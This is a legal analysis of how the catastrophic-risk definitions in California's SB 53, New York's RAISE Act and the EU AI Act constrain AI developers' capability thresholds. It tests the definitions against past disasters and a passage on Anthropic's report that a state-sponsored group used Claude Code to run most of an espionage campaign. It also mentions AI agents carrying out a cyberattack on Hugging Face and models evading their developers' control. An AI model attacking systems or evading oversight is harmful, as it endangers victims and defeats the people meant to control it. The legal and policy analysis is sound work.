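# Statutory definitions of catastrophic harm and the limits they place on developers' AI capability thresholds

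## The three laws and the thresholds developers set

In a frontier AI framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will keep them from causing a disaster. Companies often call this document a frontier safety framework. In most of them, the company names an ability that would be dangerous in a model, explains how it will test for it, and lists the protections it will put in place before it releases a model with that ability or relies heavily on one internally.

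Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. California has since made them compulsory for large developers, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and its code of practice prescribes a similar document. Under all three regimes, the legislature has defined the relevant harms, with varying precision, and the developer decides what level of capability is too high. How far the legal definition of harm limits the developer's decision is less clear than it seems, partly because people use the word "threshold" for several different things.

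### Harm, capability and compute

A harm definition is the part of a law that specifies the kind and size of harm its duties concern. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk", and New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The harm must involve more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The EU AI Act's counterpart, "systemic risk", has no such figure.

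A capability threshold is a level of model ability, defined by the developer, at which the developer says it will assess further or add safeguards. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can help someone with undergraduate training in biology to make a known pathogen. That promise describes an ability that testers can try to measure, for instance by having people attempt a task with and without the model's help. It doesn't mention deaths, and estimating casualties from it requires further assumptions about who would misuse the model, how often, and with what success.

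A compute threshold is the amount of training computation that brings a model under a law. Both state laws set it at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that figure. The threshold does not measure harm, so it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with less computation. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

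A single clause in SB 53 connects harm to capability. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The clause allows several tiers of threshold but does not list abilities or set a test or passing score. That omission may have been deliberate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The report also says that California, as it implements the law, still has to decide how detailed a framework should be.

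News coverage also uses "threshold" for the point at which a developer must report an incident to the state. Pho (2026) used the word this way in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writing that an attack by OpenAI's AI agents had fallen short of SB 53's threshold. This reporting duty has its own triggers, some much lower than fifty casualties, and a developer's capability thresholds do not affect it.

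### California: SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

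Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, so only they have to describe capability thresholds. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations, and California law would not require it to describe any thresholds.

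The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The wording of a threshold therefore has legal weight, and a company that writes a strict one takes on a duty that a laxer competitor does not have.

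An accusation of roughly this kind has already surfaced. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the view of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. In November 2026 the Attorney General did take OpenAI to court, over the July cyberattack that its agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes and does not cite SB 53. (The omission proves less than it might seem to, since California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.)

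OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The statute already requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The department will therefore reconsider the compute threshold each year, while the fifty-person and billion-dollar figures in the definition of catastrophic risk will stay the same unless the legislature revisits them on its own initiative.

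### New York: the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to revise the text, and signed the revision on 27 March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the revision as bringing the Act into line with California's law. Commentary from before the revision often discusses "critical harm", a definition that the new text replaced.

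The revising bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold and revenue test as SB 53. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. As in California, only large frontier developers need a framework. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

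New York gives its regulator more to do, through a new office inside the Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must pay a share of its costs. The Attorney General can sue for penalties, again including when a developer fails to follow its own framework, but private citizens cannot sue.

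The office may also adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. DWT points out that the California agency has no comparably broad power. The January start date does not depend on any such rules, so a developer cannot wait for them, but it should watch for proposals in the New York State Register. A rule could plausibly require developers to explain their thresholds in their frameworks more fully than the statute requires. It could not change how large a harm must be to meet the definition, because the statute sets that figure.

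### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way wherever that happens. Congress had not preempted SB 53 by early December 2026, though several people in Washington had tried to make that happen.

An executive order from President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In spring 2026, DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot undo a state statute by itself, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

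In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards, including standards for assessing catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft followed in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

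None of these federal bills has become law. Meanwhile, states have continued to legislate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, counts Illinois as a third state with an enacted frontier AI law. For now, developers have to treat the state definition of harm as the one that applies. If a federal bill advances, its definition of harm is the part to read first, because a different minimum severity would change what developers' thresholds have to cover.

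### The European Union: the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products, with stricter duties for those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this stricter category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. The rules bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue or where it has its headquarters.

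The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as scheduled. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines.

Legislation known as the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies build into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028, but left the rules for advanced models on schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports a Commission statement that the AI Office's enforcement from August would include advanced models that may pose systemic risks.

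It is unclear how forcefully the AI Office will enforce the Act. Gao recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

A provider can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code). Providers that sign the EU Code write their own capability thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. Much as in the United States, officials define the harm, and companies decide what level of capability is concerning.

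### Harms below the line and thresholds above it

A developer that wanted a less demanding framework could try to narrow it by ignoring harms too small to reach the severity line, or by setting its capability thresholds so high that they catch only harms far beyond that line. These two approaches raise separate legal questions.

A developer's framework might have a single threshold for chemical weapons, requiring extra safeguards once a model could help someone kill a thousand people. If testers conclude that the developer's small model could help someone poison a dozen guests at a dinner, and that its large model could help someone kill two hundred people in a railway station, neither model meets the threshold and the developer doesn't add safeguards to either.

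For the small model, the developer can point to the statute. A dozen deaths is fewer than fifty, so this is not a catastrophic risk, and the framework exists to manage catastrophic risks. (The developer may still owe something to the dinner guests under other law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave existing duties in place.)

That defence doesn't work for the large model. Two hundred deaths is well above the number in the definition, and if the rest of the definition is met, this is the sort of risk the framework is supposed to address. The developer would have to argue instead that its freedom to define its own thresholds lets it disregard every attack that kills between fifty-one and a thousand people. A court could accept the argument about the dinner and reject the one about the station without contradicting itself.

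The argument about the dinner is different in the EU, which sets no minimum number of deaths. Instead of arguing that a dozen deaths is below the minimum, the provider would have to show that the harm is not systemic in kind or scale. The argument about the station is much the same, because providers that follow the EU Code also decide where their own tiers begin.

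## Reading the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York

Two hundred deaths in a railway station would meet the death threshold in the state definition. Whether those deaths count also depends on what the model did, how much the developer's own activity contributed, and whether they came from a single incident.

California put the definition in section 22757.11(c) of its Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. New York put it in section 1420(3) of its General Business Law, through the revising bill that the New York State Senate has published. Apart from the way the two states write the numbers, the wording is identical: a single long sentence with three exclusions after it. Broken up, the sentence requires all of the following:

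1. There is a "foreseeable and material risk".
2. The risk comes from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
3. That activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
5. The harm arises from "a single incident".
6. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of these things:
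   - gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
   - commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
   - evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must satisfy every numbered item to meet the definition, but some items can be satisfied in more than one way. The harm can be measured in people or money, and any one of the listed kinds of conduct satisfies the conduct item. The definition therefore excludes a large enough harm if the model did none of the listed things, as well as listed conduct that could not plausibly lead to a harm of that size.

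Short summaries tend to omit that the definition requires both a level of harm and a specified kind of conduct. Listing mass casualties, weapons help and loss of control side by side gives the impression that any one of them is enough. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gave the definition as serious injury to more than fifty people or $1 billion in damages, which leaves out both the conduct and the deaths.

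### A foreseeable and material risk

The definition covers risk, so it can apply even if nobody has been harmed. If a model escapes its developer's control during a test and does no damage, the episode can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, as long as the same behaviour could foreseeably lead to a disaster in another setting. Harm that has already resulted from such a risk falls under a separate term, "critical safety incident", and the developer must report it.

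Neither act punishes a developer for the disaster itself. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* divided California's maximum penalty of $1 million by fifty victims to get $20,000 per life, but the penalty is for breaking the act's publication and reporting duties or the company's own framework. A developer that had met all of those duties would owe no penalty under SB 53, even if many people had died.

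Neither legislature defined "foreseeable" or "material." In negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated its general kind. A court that applied this standard would consider what a competent developer could have anticipated, so a harm could be foreseeable even if the company had declined to run an obvious test that would have revealed the risk.

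The word "material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but it sets no probability threshold, and probability may not be the only factor. In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude. Under that test, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic could be material even if the same chance of sixty deaths is not. It is not yet known whether a court would apply the test to the definition of catastrophic risk.

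California's drafters seem to have once expected developers to make this judgement openly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 draft, which required a developer's safety document to explain how, if at all, the developer excluded models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks". The enacted act dropped this requirement and gives no other guidance on the word "material".

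### What has to contribute to the harm

Under both acts, a company can create a catastrophic risk with a model that it never releases. The acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. "Use" therefore covers what the company does with the model in-house, and "storage" covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a server where someone could steal them.

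The developer's activity has to "materially contribute" to the harm, which is less than causing it. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the test with the words "will result in", which are harder to satisfy. Suppose a trained chemist has a laboratory and money but cannot keep a nerve agent stable, and a model solves that problem. The chemist is the main cause of the deaths that follow. The developer could fairly argue that releasing the model did not "result in" the deaths, but would have a much weaker argument that it did not contribute to them.

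New York's act, unlike California's, preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm. The clause is in the penalty provisions, so it doesn't change the definition, but a developer in the chemist's case would surely cite it.

California's act contains a second version of the definition, in the Labor Code, for its whistleblower protections. This version covers any "foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, adaptable model of any size. The protections can therefore cover a safety employee at a frontier developer who warns about a model too small to reach the compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made the same point at a hearing on 11 September 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Only the version limited to frontier models matters for capability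 thresholds.

### More than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars

Both figures in the definition follow the words "more than", so exactly 50 victims or exactly $1 billion is not enough. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* incorrectly gives the first figure as "50 or more people", though an error of one person hardly matters in practice.

Leaving out the injured can greatly reduce the casualty count. A table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's figure as "50+ deaths". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), makes a similar error in its opening synopsis but gives the full definition on the next page. The statutes count both deaths and serious injuries, and the natural reading is that they are added together.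 On that reading, if a nerve agent kills twelve people and leaves forty-five with lasting lung damage, the total is fifty-seven and the harm is large enough, but a developer using the law firm's table would count only the twelve deaths.

Casualties and property damage count separately, so an attack that causes forty deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. The definition doesn't limit where in the world the victims or property can be. Neither act adjusts the $1 billion damage threshold for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms.

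#### Serious injury

The acts do not define "serious injury", and the two states' penal laws, which are obvious sources for a definition, set different standards. California's Penal Code, in its provisions on battery, counts a concussion, a broken bone or a loss of consciousness as "serious bodily injury". New York's stricter definition of "serious physical injury" requires a substantial risk of death, or lasting disfigurement or impairment. If a gas leak knocked sixty people unconscious and all of them recovered by the next day, their injuries might count as serious under California's definition but not under New York's.

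The phrase arguably also covers more than physical injury. The drafters wrote "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere in the same acts, so they knew how to limit the term. But the phrase comes directly after "death", which suggests that they meant physical injury. A developer that wants a usable threshold will have to choose a meaning and write it down.

#### Damage to, or loss of, property

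Property includes "tangible or intangible property", so destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency should both qualify. It is less clear that lost income does. If a cyberattack shut down a payment network for a week without destroying anything, and shops lost $3 billion in sales, a developer could argue that no property was damaged or lost, since the shops never owned the sales they failed to make. The state could answer that the network's owners lost the use of their property, though the value of that loss might be well under $3 billion.

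The July draft instead referred to damage to "rights in money or property". That phrase may not have settled the question either, but its mention of money gave the state a stronger argument. This may be the most important open question about financial harm, since cyberattacks often cost more in interruption than in repairs.

Both acts expressly exclude losses in the value of equity. If a break-in costs a listed company $300 million to put right and its shares lose $8 billion in value, only the $300 million counts towards the total. The exclusion mentions only equity, so it is unclear whether a collapse in the price of bonds or a digital token would count.

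### A single incident

The July draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text keeps only "single incident". Commentary from that summer, such as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, uses the longer phrase, so summaries written before enactment may be outdated.

The shorter version matters most for harm that builds up in small amounts. If a model, acting alone, defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each over six months, the total loss would be $2 billion. The July version would easily have covered this as a scheme. Now the developer can argue that there were 100,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. The state would reply that one model carrying out one plan is one incident, however many victims it has. The deletion helps the developer because courts often infer that a legislature removed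 words for a reason.

An engineered disease is an easier case, even if it kills people in forty countries over two years. The deaths don't have to happen together, because the harm only has to *arise from* a single incident, and one release of a pathogen is a single incident in any ordinary sense.

At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, and said this might or might not fall within the bill's definitions. Under the final wording it almost certainly does not, because the harm must arise from a single incident and each death would follow from separate conversations.

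### The conduct

The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things. Read literally, "involving" would allow the listed conduct to be part of the incident without directly causing the deaths.

#### Weapons

Of the listed kinds of conduct, only help with weapons covers a model that merely assists a person. The weapon must be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, so help with conventional explosives does not count even if hundreds of people die.

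The help must also be "expert-level", a term the acts don't define. It could mean that the help is the sort of advice a specialist would give, or that it enables the user to do what a specialist can. If a model walks a beginner through a procedure that any specialist would find elementary, its help could be expert-level in the second sense but not the first.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaned towards the first reading in September. They wrote that each kind of listed conduct used to require expert-level knowledge. For example, they contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a model that guides a user in making a previously unknown one.

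#### Cyberattacks and crimes

A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July draft was much wider and covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If a gang had a model write its malware but chose the targets itself and did $3 billion of damage to hospital systems, the attack would seem to fall outside the enacted text, because people directed it and the text doesn't limit "human oversight" to well-meaning humans. If the gang instead gave the model a list of hospitals and left it to plan and carry out the attacks, they would probably count, because giving a model a goal and leaving it unattended is hardly meaningful supervision.

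Wiener's examples don't fit the amended text very well. When a colleague asked him in September for the worst scenarios, he included AI that would "make it easier to shut down the banking system". The July draft covered that, but after the amendments of 5 September, making an attack easier for a human attacker isn't enough to meet the definition.

The same amendments changed the list of crimes. The July version covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", if committed with only "limited human intervention". The final list is murder, assault, extortion and theft, so it no longer covers arson and kidnapping, which are both serious felonies in California.

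The remaining crimes depend on a state of mind. Murder requires malice, and theft generally requires intent to deprive the owner of property. The test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, but neither statute specifies what intent to attribute to that hypothetical human.

This matters most for accidents. Suppose a hospital group lets a model set drug doses with nobody checking, and a mistake kills sixty patients in one night. The definition probably isn't met, because a human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault, no weapon was involved, and the model was doing the job its users gave it. California's legislative findings mention catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use, but of the examples that follow, only loss of control is clearly a malfunction.

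#### Evading control

Evading the control of the developer or the user requires neither a crime nor a weapon, so this criterion could cover some accidents that the others exclude. If the nurses had noticed the first few deaths and told the dosing system to stop, and it had continued, the later deaths might well count towards the total. That would depend largely on why it continued. The acts define neither "control" nor "evading", and a system that never registered the command has arguably malfunctioned rather than evaded control.

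### The exclusions

A risk that meets every element of the definition can still fall under one of three exclusions. The one that matters most for capability thresholds excludes risks from information that the model outputs if that information is also publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model".

To use the exclusion, a developer can therefore cite a textbook, a journal article or a website, but not a competitor's chatbot. This holds even if the competitor's model is free to download, or is old and small, because the definition of a foundation model sets no minimum size. If five companies' models all explain a step in making a toxin and no book or website does, none of the five companies can use the exclusion.

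Each developer could still argue instead that its own model does not "materially contribute" to anything, since the other four would have given the same answer. The wording of the exclusion counts against this argument, because accepting it would let the industry raise its own baseline with every release. The history of the definition also counts against it. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill had recommended looking at marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from "prior technologies" such as search engines, and a rival's current model is not a prior technology in that sense. Committee staff quoted that recommendation when they explained the definition.

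The exclusion has other limits. It covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out an attack itself. The information must also be available in a similar form. If a model assembles working instructions from fragments in thirty papers, the developer will struggle to show that the public already had something substantially similar. The statutes don't address the harder case of a web page generated with a chatbot, where the immediate source is a website but the original source is a foundation model.

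The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would cover a lawful military operation, for example, but not the activity of state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This differs from the material contribution element in the main definition, which concerns the developer's *activity* rather than the *model*. The exclusion is narrow in practice, so a developer can't exclude a risk just because a customer built the model into a larger product. The developer has to show that the model's part in the harm was minor.

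The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The final text does not include this exclusion.

### Where the figures came from

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without specifying a number of victims. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for autonomous crimes, $500 million in damage was an alternative threshold. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a narrower bill that protected whistleblowers who reported "critical risks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The broader version, with a threshold of one hundred victims, followed in July.

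New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the bill's definition of "critical harm", which set thresholds of one hundred "or more" people and "at least" a billion dollars, where California had "more than". This difference may be the source of the "50 or more" misreading. The developer's use, storage or release of a model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

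| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial harm | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million, for some kinds of harm | No |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion, "rights in money or property" | No |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion, "rights in money or property" | No, a scheme or course of conduct also counted |
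| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion, damage to or loss of property | Yes |
| RAISE Act as revised, March 2026 | more than 50 | same as SB 53 | Yes |

California's figure fell from one hundred to fifty in the amendments of 5 September 2025. Neither the committee's analysis nor the hearing six days later gives a reason. The closest thing to an explanation is a report in the San Francisco Public Press that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, had challenged Wiener about the hundred at a hearing, telling him "That seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, recalled, "We had to pick a number." He may have meant the hundred, the fifty, or the need to have any figure. When the paper asked why the amendments were made and who made each edit, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

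Halving the required number of victims is an odd change because it widens the definition, and business groups had been asking for a narrower one. In July, a lobbyist for the Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the definition should be "simplified and narrowed", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In September, committee staff listed thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, and this change isn't on the list. The lower number may have been traded for the single-incident rule and the stricter list of conduct. That would fit the timing, but it is a guess.

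New York's figure fell from one hundred to fifty because lawmakers adopted California's entire definition when they revised the act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the revision as a condition of Governor Hochul's signature.

The fifty-person threshold doesn't appear to rest on any finding about AI or past disasters. A developer can't infer from it what level of model capability worried the drafters.

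### Who will settle the undefined terms

In California, the courts will have to decide what "serious injury", "incident", "material" and "expert-level" mean, because the Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about accepting federal incident reports in place of state ones. SB 53 provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the broader reading wherever the words allow two. That instruction is in tension with the drafting history, in which the legislature repeatedly chose narrower words.

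The first ruling on the definition may come from an employee's retaliation suit rather than a case about a framework. The Labor Code lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger that results from a catastrophic risk, and the judge might have to decide whether the danger fitted the definition. The outcome would depend on what the employee had reasonable cause to believe, so the ruling might leave the definition's exact boundary open.

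New York's act has no equivalent instruction to construe it liberally, but its new office could plausibly use its rulemaking power to define "serious injury" or "incident". The two states' definitions, which now match, could then differ in meaning, and a developer with one framework for both states would have to write its thresholds to fit the broader definition.

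## Testing real incidents against the fifty-person and billion-dollar line

No court has yet applied the definition, but past disasters give some idea of how large a harm it requires. For disasters that predate capable AI, we assume that a frontier model carried out the act or gave the attackers help they needed, and that the developer's activity contributed materially. We then check whether the harm was large enough, whether it came from a single incident, and whether the definition covers that kind of conduct.

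These tests apply a definition of risk to actual outcomes. An attack that killed five people might easily have killed five hundred, and a developer has to consider both possibilities. If an event falls outside the definition, that shows only that a harm of that size and kind would not meet it.

### Deaths and injuries

On 20 March 1995, five members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult punctured bags of sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020. If only deaths counted, the attack would fall far below the fifty-person line.

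The injuries put the 1995 Tokyo subway sarin attack over the fifty-person line. Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy, in *Ataxia* (2000), a study of chemical and biological terrorism, reported that hospitals and clinics saw 5,510 patients. Of these, 17 were in critical condition, 37 were severely ill and 984 were moderately ill, mostly with vision problems.

The critical and severe cases come to 54, only three more than the minimum of 51. Adding the deaths may not raise the total by much, because some of the people who died are probably among those cases. If the moderate cases also count as serious injuries, the total is over a thousand, about twenty times the minimum. The attack passes either way, but the margin is unclear because neither state has defined "serious injury".

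The cult released the gas on five trains, but it did so within minutes and under one plan, so the attack should count as a "single incident." Expert-level help with making sarin is also plainly on the list of conduct.

By contrast, the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in 2001 did not reach the fifty-person line. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 22 cases of the disease, five of them fatal. Even if every case was a serious injury, that is less than half the number required.

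The anthrax letters came closer to the billion-dollar line than to the fifty-person one. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia, in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (2012), estimate that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million. Contamination is property damage on any sensible reading, but that is about a third of what the definition requires. An FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion, which presumably includes substantial costs besides cleaning. The letters also went out in two batches, three weeks apart, so a developer could argue that they were two incidents and that the damage from each should be counted separately.

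I would not conclude from this that a model able to help someone make anthrax powder is outside the definition.

The toll was low because of how the attacker chose to deliver the powder. The same powder could foreseeably have made far more than fifty people seriously ill if it had been released in a busy station or through a ventilation system.

### Destroyed property and lost business

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers sent malware called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and scrambled victims' data beyond recovery. Andy Greenberg, in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The US Justice Department, which charged six officers in 2020, said three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion.

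Some of the $10 billion in losses from NotPetya was lost business, but the attack also destroyed huge amounts of data and software, which are intangible property. It probably passes the billion-dollar test, and it could well count as a single incident because it began with one poisoned update.

NotPetya does not meet the conduct requirement. If the officers had used a frontier model to write the malware and then released it themselves, people would still have directed the attack, and a model's help to human attackers is not enough outside the weapons category. The state could point out that nobody supervised the malware once it was loose, but the definition covers the model's own conduct, and malware written by a model is not the model. The result would change if the officers had given a model a general goal and left it to choose how to pursue it, write the code and release it.

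The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was caused by a faulty update from the security company, not an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

If an unsupervised model had written and sent that update, the outage would fall outside the definition, whatever it cost, because, like the hospital dosing error, it would be an unintended error made while the model was doing its assigned job. Even if the model had continued despite an order to stop, the state would have to show more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. That would be hard, because most of the computers worked again once staff had deleted a single file. The sharp fall in CrowdStrike's shares would not count toward the total, because the definition excludes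 losses in equity value.

The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shows the property problem more clearly. After hackers broke into its network, the company shut down its own systems to contain the attack, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyberattacks by their economic effect, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, or roughly $2.5 billion. Most of that was lost production at the company and its suppliers.

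Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million (about $260 million) in direct costs from the attack for the quarter to September. The attack falls far below the billion-dollar line if only such costs count as damage to property, but well above it if lost production counts too. Even then, it would fall outside the definition because human hackers carried it out, so what counts as damage to property would decide the result only if a model had acted alone.

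### One theft or millions

OneCoin was a fake cryptocurrency sold through a worldwide network of recruiters. According to the US Justice Department, at least 3.5 million victims put in more than $4 billion between late 2014 and late 2016, an average of a little over $1,100 each. If a model had run the whole scheme unsupervised, writing the pitches and collecting the money, the conduct would be theft by false pretense, which the definition lists, and the money would be lost property. Whether the scheme met the definition would then depend on whether millions of small payments over two years are a single incident.

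The state can argue from the statute's wording that a fraud with many victims is a single incident. The statute names theft by false pretense, which usually means fraud, and frauds that reach a billion dollars usually have many victims. If each victim were a separate incident, the legislature would have named a crime that could hardly ever meet the billion-dollar threshold.

There is at least one counterexample, though. In February 2025, thieves tricked staff at the exchange Bybit into approving a transfer and took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea. This single deception and theft passes the billion-dollar test without combining losses from separate incidents. It would be outside the definition because people directed it, but it shows that the words "false pretense" would still have an effect on the narrow reading. The drafters' deletion of "scheme, or course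 of conduct" also favors the developer, so OneCoin is probably outside the definition.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

The remaining cases involve real AI models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, before SB 53 became law, so applying the statute to this case is also hypothetical.

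The campaign's demonstrated harm falls well short of the fifty-person and billion-dollar line. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and gave no figure for losses. The spies mostly copied data, which its owners still have. The state could argue that a stolen trade secret loses much of its value, and a valuable enough design might be worth a billion dollars, but the state would need evidence. It might also have to add up losses from several victims, which raises the OneCoin problem again.

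Whether the conduct qualifies is a closer question. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, with five to twenty minutes of human attention.

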